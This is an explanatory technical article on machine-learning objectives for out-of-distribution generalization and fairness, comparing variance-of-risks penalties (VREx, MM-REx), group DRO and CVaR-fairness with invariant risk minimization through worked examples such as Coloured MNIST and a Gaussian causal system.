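# Equal losses across environments: variance-of-risks and CVaR objectives compared with invariant risk minimization

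## Environments, risks and features that shift

In supervised learning, a model learns to predict a label from an input, for example an animal's name from a photograph. The training data often come from several sources, such as different hospitals, countries, cameras or experimental conditions. Some features of the input predict the label equally well in every source, while others predict it well in one source and badly in another. A model that relies on the second kind may fail on a new source. Some methods address this by making the model's average loss the same in every training source. Variance Risk Extrapolation (VREx) penalises the variance of these averages, and CVaR-fairness minimises the mean of the worst ones. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead seeks features for which the same classifier is the best one in every source.

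*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier for cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape. It then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and the cows stand on pasture in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from the other. Grass is good evidence for a cow in both countries, but its strength differs, which suggests that the link may not hold elsewhere. Shuffling the two collections together removes this evidence. Shuffling is nevertheless common practice. For example, the creators of MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits, deliberately gave the training and test sets similar mixes of writers.

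### Risk, pooling and invariance

An environment is one such source of data, with its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. Many papers call it a domain. A loss function scores a single prediction. The zero-one loss, for instance, charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, while the squared error charges the square of the miss. The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

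R_e(f) = E_e[loss(f(X), Y)]

Under the zero-one loss the risk is simply the error rate.

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the default way to train a model, minimises the average loss over the pooled examples from all environments, so each environment counts in proportion to its number of examples. This makes sense if future data will come from the same mixture. Arjovsky and colleagues pursue the harder goal of keeping the largest risk low across a wide set of environments, most of which are not in the training data.

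No method can meet that target for arbitrary environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which introduced VREx, points out that every method has to assume something about how the test environments relate to the training ones. VREx assumes that the training environments reveal the directions in which the data vary, and that a test environment may lie further out in the same directions.

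A feature is invariant if its relation to the label Y is the same in every environment, and shifting, or spurious, if that relation differs. An invariant predictor uses only invariant features. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* takes "the same relation" to mean that the whole distribution of Y given the feature stays fixed, whereas IRM, with the usual losses, requires only the mean of that distribution to stay fixed. A feature can meet IRM's requirement but not the stricter one when labels are noisier in one environment than in another, because extra noise can widen the distribution without changing its mean.

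Invariance is also easy to achieve without making useful predictions. A predictor that ignores the input and always gives the same answer is invariant whenever the mean of Y is the same across environments.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Two environments can differ in their inputs X or in how the label Y depends on X. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of X while the distribution of Y given X stays fixed. For example, one archive holds more photographs of calves than another, but any given photograph would get the same label in both. Concept shift is a change in the distribution of Y given X, so the best prediction for the same input depends on the environment.

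Under pure covariate shift, the complete input is an invariant feature, so every predictor counts as invariant and there is nothing to drop. The risks may still differ, because one environment may contain more hard inputs or because a small model has used its limited capacity on the inputs that were common in training. A gap between risks therefore does not prove that a model uses a shifting feature. The two kinds of change can also occur together, including in both running examples below.

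### Coloured MNIST as error rates

Arjovsky and colleagues built Coloured MNIST to make ERM fail. They gave each digit image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flipped that label at random in 25% of cases to get the final one. They coloured each image red or green according to its final label, then swapped the colour at random in 10% of cases in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Shape therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment, while colour does so 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment.

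*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) replaces the images with two input bits, one for shape and one for colour, each of which disagrees with the label at a known rate. This reduces the problem to a table of error rates that one can reason about by hand.

| Rule | Training environment A | Training environment B | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
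| Predict from colour | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

With equally large training environments, the pooled error is 0.15 for colour and 0.25 for shape, so ERM selects the colour rule. Reading both bits does not improve on this. In the pooled data, colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% of the images, and colour is wrong and shape right in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25%. The best combined rule therefore follows colour whenever the two disagree, so it gives the same answers as the colour rule and has a test error of 0.90.

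More data would not help, because the rates in the table are already those for unlimited data. Reweighting the environments would not help either, because any mixture of A and B gives colour an error between 0.10 and 0.20, which is still below 0.25.

Trained networks roughly match the table. Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks with ERM, which reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, where the pure colour rule would score 85% and 10%. The training accuracy is higher than any rule on the two bits can reach, so the networks had presumably memorised some of the label noise. When the team removed the colour from all images before training, ERM reached 73.0% in the test environment, close to the 75% ceiling for shape.

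In the training columns, colour's error doubles from A to B while shape's stays the same, a warning sign that averaging over the pool hides. The inputs change too. Shape and colour agree in 70% of the images in A, 65% in B and 30% in the test, so the example mixes a change in the inputs with a change in what colour implies about the label.

### A three-variable Gaussian system

The other running example has numbers in place of images. Three independent noise variables, N1, NY and N2, follow Gaussian distributions with mean zero and variances v1, vY and v2. They generate the data in order:

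X1 = N1
Y = X1 + NY
X2 = Y + N2

The task is to predict Y from X1 and X2 under squared error. X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. Any of the three variances may differ between environments, but the equations stay the same.

For a linear predictor a·X1 + b·X2, substituting the equations into the prediction error and squaring gives the risk:

R = (1 − a − b)²·v1 + (1 − b)²·vY + b²·v2

Predicting with X1 alone (a = 1, b = 0) has risk vY, and predicting with X2 alone at full weight (a = 0, b = 1) has risk v2. The best predictor within one environment puts weight v2/(vY + v2) on X1 and vY/(vY + v2) on X2. X1 differs from Y by NY and X2 differs from Y by N2, so the feature with less noise gets the larger weight.

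Those weights show which changes matter.

| Variance that changes | Y given X1 | Y given X1 and X2 |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | unchanged | unchanged (covariate shift) |
| v2 | unchanged | best weights change |
| vY | same mean, different spread | best weights change |

Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on which inputs the model uses. A change in v1 is pure covariate shift for a model that has access to both inputs. For a model that uses only X2, it is concept shift, because the best coefficient on X2 alone, (v1 + vY)/(v1 + vY + v2), depends on v1.

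Arjovsky and colleagues use a special case in which N1 and NY share one variance, equal to 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, and v2 is 1 in both. (Their printed coefficients have σ where the algebra gives σ².) Least squares depends only on averages of squares and products, so with environments of equal size ERM gives the same predictor as if the shared variance were 15. It puts weight 15/16 on X2 and 1/16 on X1. Its risks are about 0.92 and 0.96, against 10 and 20 for the predictor that uses X1 alone, so the incentive to use X2 is even stronger than the incentive to use colour in the other example. In a new environment with v2 = 100 and vY = 10, the ERM predictor has a risk of about 88, while the X1 predictor still has a risk of 10. The ERM predictor's risk grows without limit as v2 increases.

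In this special case, the invariant predictor has unequal risks, 10 and 20, and the ERM predictor has nearly equal ones, because vY changes between environments. If vY is the same everywhere, so is the risk of the X1 predictor. This holds for linear models in general. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) shows that the causal predictor's risk is the mean square of the noise in Y, whatever happens to the inputs. An argument for equal losses therefore needs a premise about label noise as well as one about the features.

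### Where the demand for equality came from

The causal reading of these examples is older than VREx and IRM. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) wanted to identify the direct causes of a target variable Y from data gathered under several experimental conditions, without knowing what each condition had altered. They assumed that Y is a linear combination of its causes plus noise, with the same coefficients and noise distribution in every environment. In a linear causal model, this holds as long as the conditions change other variables but not the equation for Y. Regressing Y on its direct causes then gives residuals with the same distribution in every environment. A regression that omits a cause or includes an effect of Y often does not.

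Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the candidate variables. The faster of its two versions fits one regression to the pooled data for each subset and rejects the subset if the mean or variance of the residuals differs between environments. The method then returns only the variables that appear in every remaining subset. With valid tests at the 5% level, the output includes a false cause at most 5% of the time.

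In one gene-knockout dataset, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied more under interventions than in the observational data, which ruled out the empty subset. Once Peters and colleagues conditioned on the activity of another gene, YPL273W, they could no longer detect a difference. The method's guarantee makes it conservative. Given a single environment, it reports no causes because the empty subset is not rejected.

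Under squared error, the risk is the variance of the residuals plus the square of their mean, so if the residuals have equal means and variances across environments, the risks are equal too. The converse does not hold, so equality of risks is a weaker condition. It is also much easier to impose on a neural network, for which searching through subsets of pixels would be infeasible because p variables have 2^p subsets.

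Both demands have the same problem when the noise of Y differs between environments. In the Gaussian example with vY at 10 and 20, the residuals of the correct predictor have different variances, which is why Arjovsky and colleagues reject residual matching. They allow the noise of Y to change between environments because this does not alter the best prediction, whereas Peters and colleagues rule out such changes in their basic assumption.

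The causal approach gives a reason to expect invariance to carry over to new environments. Assuming that the environments arise from interventions on the inputs and that the mechanism producing Y stays fixed, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) summarises results showing that, if any input may be intervened on, only the predictor built on the causes of Y has the same predictive distribution in every environment. Two or three training environments cover far fewer interventions, so a shifting feature can look stable because nothing in the training data has disturbed it.

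Fairness research arrived at equal risks for a different purpose. Its environments are groups of people divided by a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, call a predictor perfectly fair if every group has the same average loss, a definition they credit to earlier work. With the zero-one loss, this means equal error rates. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) measures unfairness by the absolute difference between the risks of two subgroups.

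If one treats the two training environments of Coloured MNIST as groups, the shape rule is perfectly fair, with a risk of 0.25 in both, and the colour rule is not. A coin flip is also perfectly fair, with a risk of 0.50 in both. Williamson and Menon therefore minimise the average risk together with a measure of how far the group risks deviate from one another, and VREx combines the same two ingredients. In fairness, the goal is equal risks across the known groups, and a predictor that achieves them at low average risk meets that goal. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses equality as a means to good predictions in unsampled environments, where it helps only if it makes the model give up the features that will shift.

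## Penalising the variance of risks

VREx attaches a cost to gaps between risks, such as the gap between colour's error rates in the two training environments of Coloured MNIST. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, the conference version of the 2020 paper that introduced the method, minimise

R_1 + … + R_m + β·Var(R_1, …, R_m)

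Here m is the number of training environments, and Var is the average squared distance of the risks from their mean. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalises unequal risks. When β = 0, the objective is just the sum of the risks, which is ERM with every environment weighted equally.

The two terms can conflict. If a model improves in the environment where it already does best, the sum falls but the variance rises. VREx may therefore raise the risk in that environment, and Krueger and colleagues argue that this is sometimes necessary for good predictions elsewhere.

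### One training step

Each training step draws a batch of examples from every environment. The average loss on each batch estimates that environment's risk, and the objective uses the mean and variance of these estimates. The optimiser then moves the parameters against the gradient of the whole objective.

A change in R_e alters its own distance from the mean and also shifts the mean itself. The effects through the mean cancel, because the distances from a mean always sum to zero. What remains is a weighted sum of the environments' gradients, in which environment e has the weight

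w_e = 1 + 2β·(R_e − mean)/m

VREx is thus ERM with weights that change at every step. The weights always sum to m, so the penalty only moves weight from low-risk environments to high-risk ones. If R_e is more than m/(2β) below the mean, its weight is negative, and that environment's term pushes its loss up. Qiao and Low (2024) derive the same weights in *Understanding Domain Generalization* for a version of the objective that averages the risks instead of summing them. Their penalty coefficient equals β/m, so with two environments, a β of 80 here corresponds to a coefficient of 40 in their version.

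For a model that follows colour, the risks are 0.10 in A and 0.20 in B, with a mean of 0.15. The weights are 1 − 0.05β for A and 1 + 0.05β for B. A's weight reaches zero at β = 20, and at β = 80 the weights are −3 and 5. Replacing colour with shape would raise the risk by 0.15 in A and by 0.05 in B. The weighted change is −3 × 0.15 + 5 × 0.05 = −0.20, so the step moves towards shape even though both risks increase.

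*Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) points out that group DRO always follows a non-negatively weighted average of the environments' gradients, whereas VREx can take steps that no such average can produce.

Whether that freedom helps depends on why one environment is easier. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the variance penalty to a language model that should behave equally safely in different contexts, one of which gives a reliable training signal. Closing the gap by getting worse in the reliable context would be a failure, so the method blocks the penalty's gradient there, and the penalty can only improve the other contexts. The same change would defeat VREx on Coloured MNIST, where the penalty removes colour only because it can make the model worse in A. With the penalty's gradient blocked in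 A, the weights at the colour rule would be 1 and 1 + 0.05β. Both are positive, and the colour rule has the lower risk in both environments.

### Group DRO with negative weights

Krueger and colleagues motivate the penalty with a second objective, MM-REx, which extends group DRO. Group DRO minimises the largest training risk. This is equivalent to minimising the largest weighted average of the risks, with non-negative weights that sum to one, because the largest average puts all the weight on the worst environment. On Coloured MNIST, the largest training risk is 0.20 for a classifier that uses colour and 0.25 for one that uses shape, so group DRO selects the colour classifier.

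MM-REx still requires the weights to sum to one but lets each of them fall to a bound λ_min, which may be negative. To find the worst weights, write each risk as the largest risk minus a shortfall. Since the weights sum to one, the weighted sum equals the largest risk minus the weighted shortfalls. No shortfall is negative, so the sum is greatest when every environment except the worst has the smallest weight allowed, λ_min. The worst environment takes the rest, 1 − (m − 1)·λ_min. This gives the closed form

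MM-REx = (1 − m·λ_min)·(largest risk) + λ_min·(sum of risks)

or, rearranged,

MM-REx = mean + (1 − m·λ_min)·(largest risk − mean)

In the rearranged form, three methods differ only in the value of λ_min. When λ_min = 1/m, the second term vanishes, leaving ERM with equal weights. When λ_min = 0, the objective is the largest risk, as in group DRO. When λ_min is negative, the objective extrapolates linearly beyond the largest risk. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, describe all three as a single worst-case problem with different sets of permitted weights.

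### What the negative weights stand for

A risk is the sum, over all possible examples, of each example's probability times its loss. It is therefore linear in the data distribution, so a weighted sum of risks equals the risk on the same weighted sum of distributions. That distribution is a pool of the training data if all the weights are positive, but lies beyond the training environments if one is negative.

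Weights of −0.5 on environment A and 1.5 on environment B give a point on the line from A through B, past B by half the distance between them. Colour's error rate there is 1.5 × 20% − 0.5 × 10% = 25%, the same as shape's. The test environment, where colour's error rate is 90%, lies on the same line, at weights of −7 and 8.

Krueger and colleagues picture the risk as a plane over the space of distributions. If the training risks are unequal, the plane slopes, and the risk can change more the further a new environment lies from the training ones. If they are equal, the plane is flat along the directions in which the training environments differ, so the risk stays the same however far one extrapolates in those directions. The guarantee covers only those directions, and m environments supply at most m − 1 of them. Coloured MNIST has just one, the reliability of colour, and extrapolating along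 it gives no information about the risk in a new environment where shape is less reliable.

A small example in the paper's appendix has an input X with three values and a label Y with two. Only the labels at X = 2 change between one pair of environments. Suppose that X = 2 occurs with each label with probability 0.10 in two of the three environments, and with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15 in the third. ERM pools the environments and predicts the more common label with probability 0.35/0.60, or about 58%. Extrapolation magnifies the change until favouring either label leads to a high loss. The safe prediction at X = 2 is 50%, which gives the same loss whichever label occurs.

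Extrapolation can also affect a model when only the mix of inputs changes. Krueger and colleagues consider a model that has to label inputs "costly" or "cheap" without being able to tell them apart. Suppose a missed costly input incurs a loss of 4 and a false alarm a loss of 1, and costly inputs make up 30% of one environment and 40% of the other. Always answering "costly" has risks of 0.7 and 0.6, and both ERM and group DRO select it. Answering "costly" at random 80% of the time has a risk of 0.8 whatever the mix. This is the only strategy with equal risks in the two environments, and it is worse in both. It does better only where costly inputs make up less than 20%, because always answering "costly" then has a risk above 0.8. Whether equalising the risks is worthwhile depends on how likely such an environment is.

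### Negative probabilities

Going far enough in any direction produces a "distribution" with negative probabilities. With two environments and weights of −k and 1 + k, an example's probability becomes negative if its probability in the second environment is less than k/(1 + k) times its probability in the first. The probabilities still sum to one, but no dataset could have negative ones.

On Coloured MNIST, a bound of λ_min = −7 includes the test environment, which has weights of −7 on A and 8 on B, but it also permits weights of 8 on A and −7 on B. No environment can have those reversed weights, because colour would have to disagree with the label −60% of the time and a rule that always contradicts the colour would have an error rate of 160%. Both ends of the range are possible environments only down to λ_min = −1, where colour's error rate runs from 0 to 0.30.

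Negative probabilities appear with less extrapolation when the training environments already differ more. Krueger and colleagues use an example with two binary inputs. The first equals 1 with probability 0.4 or 0.6, the second with probability 0.1 or 0.9, and each of the four combinations is an environment. At λ_min = −1/2, the extrapolated probabilities for the first input range from 0.2 to 0.8, which are still valid, but those for the second range from −0.7 to 1.7.

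Negative densities are sometimes harmless. Suppose that in the three-variable Gaussian system only v2 changes, from 1 in one training environment to 4 in the other. Weights of −2 and 3 give a negative density near N2 = 0. But the risk of a linear predictor depends on the data only through the three variances, and the implied v2 is 3 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 10. The extrapolated risk therefore equals the risk in a Gaussian environment with v2 = 10. Weights of 3 and −2 instead imply v2 = −5, which no environment can have.

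When the weights correspond to no real environment, the MM-REx objective is no longer a worst-case risk over possible data, but it still works as a penalty. When λ_min ≤ 0, the permitted weights include those of group DRO, so a predictor cannot lower the objective below the largest training risk by doing well on impossible data.

If every training risk is a convex function of the parameters, any average of them with non-negative weights is also convex. A negative weight can destroy this convexity, and the convergence guarantees for group DRO then no longer apply. Krueger and colleagues leave open when the extrapolated risks stay convex and how negative weights affect the solutions that training finds.

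### Squared and absolute differences

The variance of a set of numbers is half the average squared difference between them, taken over all ordered pairs, including each number paired with itself:

Var = (1/(2m²))·Σ_i Σ_j (R_i − R_j)²

VREx therefore penalises every pairwise gap in risk between environments, and large gaps disproportionately. With two environments, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap. For colour, this is 0.10²/4 = 0.0025.

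With two environments, MM-REx equals the mean risk plus (1/2 − λ_min) times the absolute difference between the two risks. VREx differs only in penalising the square of that difference. With three or more environments, the two objectives also treat environments with intermediate risks differently. The table gives the gradient weights for risks of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30.

| Objective | Risk 0.10 | Risk 0.20 | Risk 0.30 |
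|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of risks (ERM) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group DRO | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MM-REx, λ_min = −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| VREx, β = 30 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

MM-REx pushes up the loss in every environment except the worst, even one with average risk, whereas VREx leaves an environment with average risk at its normal weight. Penalising the absolute differences between all pairs of risks would differ from both, because it weights each environment by the rank of its risk.

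As the risks approach each other, VREx's weights return smoothly to 1, whereas MM-REx's weights stay the same until a different environment has the highest risk, and then the two environments abruptly swap weights. A finite step of MM-REx can therefore overshoot the line of equal risks, and training may zigzag across it. Krueger and colleagues consider VREx more practical for this reason, and they use MM-REx mainly to explain the geometry.

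Xie and colleagues object that this leaves VREx without a derivation, since squaring the gaps does not follow from extrapolation, and they doubt that the name "risk extrapolation" suits it. They propose penalising the standard deviation instead:

mean + λ·(standard deviation of the risks)

Penalising the standard deviation of the risks follows from a worst-case argument. Each of the m environments starts with weight 1/m, and the weights can move up to a fixed distance from this starting point. They must still sum to one but can be negative. The weighted risk increases most when each weight changes in proportion to its environment's risk minus the mean risk, and that increase is a constant times the standard deviation. The permitted weights form a ball around equal weights, whereas those of MM-REx form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle.

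Xie and colleagues call their objective equivalent to MM-REx. The equivalence is exact for two environments, with λ = 1 − 2·λ_min. With more environments, the λ that matches a given λ_min depends on the predictor, so a fixed λ does not make the two objectives equivalent.

This result also helps interpret VREx. The gradient of the variance is twice the standard deviation times the gradient of the standard deviation, so each VREx step moves in the same direction as a step under the standard-deviation penalty with λ equal to 2β/m times the current standard deviation. As the risks converge, this λ shrinks, and so, in effect, does the ball of permitted weights.

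A low variance also limits the worst training risk. *ProME* (2026), which applies the penalty to environments that an algorithm has inferred, uses the bound

largest risk ≤ mean + √((m − 1)·Var)

For colour, the bound is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, which is exact, as it always is with two environments. With ten environments, a mean of 0.20 and the same variance, one environment could have a risk of 0.35. The bound covers only the environments used to calculate it, so a model that meets it may still fail in a new one.

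### The choice between colour and shape

The error rates on Coloured MNIST show how large the penalties have to be. The last column is for a rule that gives every image the same label, and it assumes that both labels are equally common.

| | Colour | Shape | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in A | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Risk in B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Sum of risks | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
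| Variance | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 |
| VREx | 0.30 + 0.0025·β | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MM-REx | 0.20 − 0.10·λ_min | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the choice is only between colour and shape, VREx selects shape once 0.30 + 0.0025·β exceeds 0.50, which happens when β exceeds 80. MM-REx selects shape once λ_min is below −0.5. At λ_min = −0.5, the furthest extrapolated environment is the one described above in which colour is wrong 25% of the time, as often as shape. Below −0.5, the worst case includes environments where colour is less reliable than shape.

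The threshold for β depends on the units of the loss, so it has no such meaning. In percentage points, the two predictors' risks sum to 30 and 50, and the variance of the colour predictor's risks is 25, so the threshold drops from 80 to 0.8. The threshold for λ_min stays at −0.5 because MM-REx adds quantities in the same unit.

Both thresholds depend on the loss function. The usual loss for training neural networks is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If each rule gives its answer a probability equal to its accuracy in the pooled data (85% for colour and 75% for shape), the thresholds become about 37 for β and −0.30 for λ_min. A β that works on one task is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another.

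A real model can also rely on colour in part. Consider a rule that follows colour in a fraction q of cases, chosen at random, and shape in the rest. Its risks are 0.25 − 0.15q in A and 0.25 − 0.05q in B, which gives a VREx objective of

0.50 − 0.20q + 0.0025·β·q²

For β above 40, the minimum is at q = 40/β, and no other rule based on the two bits does better. At β = 80, where shape alone and colour alone give the same objective value, the best rule follows colour half the time and has a test error of 0.575. At β = 400, it follows colour in 10% of cases and has a test error of 0.315. No finite β removes colour completely, because the penalty depends on the square of the gap in risk, which is very small when the gap is small. The MM-REx objective is linear in q, so the best rule switches from colour alone to shape alone when λ_min falls below −0.5.

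### Exact equality and the lowest risk

Both methods force the training risks to be equal in the limit, MM-REx as λ_min goes to minus infinity and VREx as β goes to infinity. If the largest and smallest risks differ by ε, the MM-REx objective exceeds the largest risk by at least |λ_min|·ε, and the variance across m environments is at least ε²/(2m), so both penalties grow without bound. If the loss is non-negative and some available predictor has equal risks that sum to S, the variance at the VREx minimum is at most S/β, because otherwise that predictor would have a lower objective. On Coloured MNIST, the predictor that uses shape has S = 0.50, so the variance is at most 0.50/β.

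Shape and the constant answer each have equal risks across environments, so the variance penalty cannot separate them at any value of β. The sum of risks can, because it is 0.50 for shape and 1.00 for the constant answer. Krueger and colleagues therefore define the principle of risk extrapolation as choosing the predictor with the lowest risk among those with exactly equal risks, and their theorems about recovering causes assume this rule.

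The rule works only if a good equal-risk predictor is available. If a model has not yet learned to recognise shapes, its options are roughly colour and the constant answer, and VREx selects the constant answer once β exceeds 280. For MM-REx the corresponding bound is −3. A strong penalty can thus leave a model with no useful feature. Memorisation causes a different problem. As Qiao and Low note, a network that has memorised every training label has zero, and therefore equal, training losses, so its empirical risks satisfy the principle whatever features it uses on new images.

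Finite data are another reason not to force the risks to be exactly equal. With 10,000 images per environment, the measured error of the shape rule has a standard error of about 0.004 in each, so sampling noise can easily produce a gap of 0.006 between the two even though the true risks are equal. Training with an extreme penalty would change the model's predictions to remove that gap. Krueger and colleagues therefore treat β and λ_min as settings to tune, which determine how far beyond the training environments the model has to be robust.

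## Minimising the worst group risks with CVaR

VREx and MM-REx can select the shape rule on Coloured MNIST because they accept a higher risk in both training environments in exchange for more equal risks. Williamson and Menon also penalise unequal risks, but one of the conditions on their objective rules out that exchange. Their method, CVaR-fairness, minimises the average risk of the groups with the highest risks.

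### Mean plus deviation

Many definitions of group fairness compare a model's predictions. Demographic parity, for example, requires the same distribution of predictions in every group. Williamson and Menon compare losses instead. They regard perfect fairness, an equal risk in every group, as an ideal, because a finite training sample cannot guarantee it on new data. In practice they choose a measure of how far the group risks deviate from one another, and call a predictor approximately fair if this deviation is below a small number ε. Training then minimises

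mean of the group risks + λ·(deviation of the group risks)

This expression is an aggregator, a rule that turns a list of risks into one number. The mean weights each group by its share of the population by default, but a user can choose other weights, such as equal ones. If the deviation is the standard deviation and there are two equally weighted groups, the penalty is λ/2 times the absolute difference between the two groups' risks.

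The paper lists seven properties that an aggregator should have, taken from mathematical finance, where a "risk measure" expresses an uncertain loss as one number. Three matter most here. Convexity means that averaging two lists of risks group by group gives a list whose value is at most the average of the two original values. Monotonicity means that a predictor never gets a higher value than another if its risk is no higher in any group. Aversity means that the value exceeds the mean whenever the group risks differ, which excludes ERM.

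The aggregator's convexity and monotonicity make training easier when each group's risk is a convex function of the model's parameters, as it is for a linear model with a convex loss. Halfway between two parameter settings, each group's risk is at most the average of its values at the two settings. Because the aggregator is monotone, its value at the halfway point is at most its value on these averaged risks. Because it is also convex, that value is at most the average of the aggregator's values at the two settings. The whole objective is therefore convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

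Another of the seven properties, positive homogeneity, requires the value to double when all the risks double. The variance quadruples instead, which is why the threshold for β in VREx depends on the units of the loss.

### The standard deviation and monotonicity

Williamson and Menon remark that the mean plus λ times the standard deviation is not convex and so falls outside their class. This appears to be a slip. The standard deviation is the length of the vector of weighted deviations from the mean, and lengths obey the triangle inequality, so the aggregator is convex for every λ ≥ 0. It may not be monotonic, however.

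By a theorem they take from the finance literature, mean plus deviation is monotone exactly when the deviation never exceeds the largest risk minus the mean. With two equally weighted groups, the standard deviation equals that difference, so the mean plus λ standard deviations is monotone up to λ = 1. With m equally weighted groups, the limit is λ = 1/√(m − 1), because the standard deviation is largest relative to that difference when one group has a low risk and all the others share a high one.

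For example, take five equally weighted groups with risks 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.33. Their mean is 0.18 and their standard deviation is about 0.082, so the aggregator's value at λ = 2 is about 0.344. If the best-off group's risk rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and the other risks stay the same, the value falls to about 0.341. This failure is expected because λ = 2 is above the limit of 0.5 for five groups.

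Their concern about optimisation is still justified, because without monotonicity a convex aggregator can produce a non-convex training objective. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and its risks in two groups are θ² and 1, both convex functions of θ. At λ = 3, the mean plus λ standard deviations is 2 at θ = 0 but only 1 at θ = −1 and θ = 1. These two points are the objective's minima, and at both of them the first group's risk is 1, equal to the second's, whereas at θ = 0 it is 0.

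### Averaging the worst share of the groups

Williamson and Menon recommend CVaR as the aggregator. Its use has spread far beyond finance, and *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2024) lists several other names for it, including superquantile, average value-at-risk and expected shortfall.

To calculate the CVaR of the group risks at level α, sort the groups by risk, keep the worst 1 − α share by weight and average over it. In the five-group example at α = 0.6, the worst 40% consists of two groups, and their average is (0.33 + 0.20)/2 = 0.265. At α = 0.5, the worst half consists of two and a half groups, so the group with risk 0.15 counts at half weight:

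(0.33 + 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.15)/2.5 = 0.242

The deviation corresponding to CVaR is CVaR minus the mean risk. Adding the mean risk gives CVaR, so the objective needs no separate λ, and α alone sets how much the worst groups count.

Equivalently, CVaR is the largest weighted average of the group risks when the weights sum to one and a group with population share p has a weight between 0 and p/(1 − α). For each of the five groups, p is 0.2. The average is largest when the worst group gets as much weight as the cap allows, then the next worst, and so on until the weights sum to one.

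| α | Cap on each weight | Weights, from lowest risk to highest | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.242 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.265 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 |

At α = 0, the caps force each group's weight to equal its share, and CVaR is the mean risk. As α approaches 1, CVaR becomes the largest risk. Williamson and Menon connect minimising the largest risk to John Rawls's maximin principle, which judges an arrangement by its worst-off members, and minimising the equally weighted mean to John Harsanyi's impartial observer, who could turn out to be anyone.

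With finitely many groups, CVaR equals the highest group risk even before α reaches 1, once the worst group's share is at least 1 − α. For five equal groups, this happens at α = 0.8. If weights follow population shares and the worst group is 1% of the population, it happens at α = 0.99. At lower values of α, the average also includes better-off groups, so a small minority can have a high risk without affecting the objective much, unless the groups are weighted equally.

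At the upper limit of its level, CVaR equals the group DRO objective, which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced as a worst case over all mixtures of the groups. At lower levels, CVaR covers fewer mixtures because the caps on group weights exclude those that differ too much from the reference shares.

### A threshold for optimisation

Sorting the groups at every training step is unnecessary. Williamson and Menon use a formula in which a threshold ρ does the sorting:

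CVaR = minimum over ρ of { ρ + (1/(1 − α))·mean of max(R_s − ρ, 0) }

Here R_s is the risk of group s. Raising ρ slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second in proportion to the share of groups whose risk exceeds ρ. The two effects balance when that share is 1 − α, so the best ρ is the α-quantile of the risks. In the five-group example at α = 0.5, the best ρ is 0.15. The groups with risks 0.20 and 0.33 exceed it by 0.05 and 0.18, so the formula gives 0.15 + 2 × (0.23/5) = 0.242, as before. Setting ρ to 0.12 or 0.20 gives larger values, 0.248 and 0.252.

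During training, the optimiser adjusts the model and the threshold ρ together. Groups with risk below the threshold contribute no gradient to the model. The threshold applies to a group's average loss, not to its individual examples. This matters with small batches, because a noisy estimate of a group's risk overstates, on average, how far the risk exceeds the threshold.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many groups CVaR averages. For n equally weighted groups, its explicit formula averages the nα largest risks, but it should average the n(1 − α) largest, as the definition of CVaR and the threshold formula both imply. At α = 0.8, the explicit formula would average the four largest of the five risks and give 0.20 instead of 0.33. It would also approach the mean as α approaches 1, although the paper correctly states that the limit is the maximum. The paper swaps α and 1 − α again where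 it treats each example as its own group and compares CVaR with the average of the k largest losses.

### Experiments on synthetic and census data

Williamson and Menon tested the objective on a synthetic dataset with two input dimensions and on Adult, a standard set of census records, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They trained linear models with a squared hinge loss, which is zero for confident correct answers, and varied α from 0.1 to 0.9. The baselines were an ordinary support vector machine and an existing method that trains under a fairness constraint. They used 100 random 80%/20% train-test splits.

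They measured predictive performance by the balanced error, which gives both labels the same weight, and unfairness by the difference between the groups' true positive rates. As α rose, the balanced error rose and the unfairness fell. The difference between the groups' squared hinge losses, which the objective acts on, also generally shrank. The trade-off between balanced error and unfairness was broadly competitive with that of the constrained method, though the direct comparison covers a single split.

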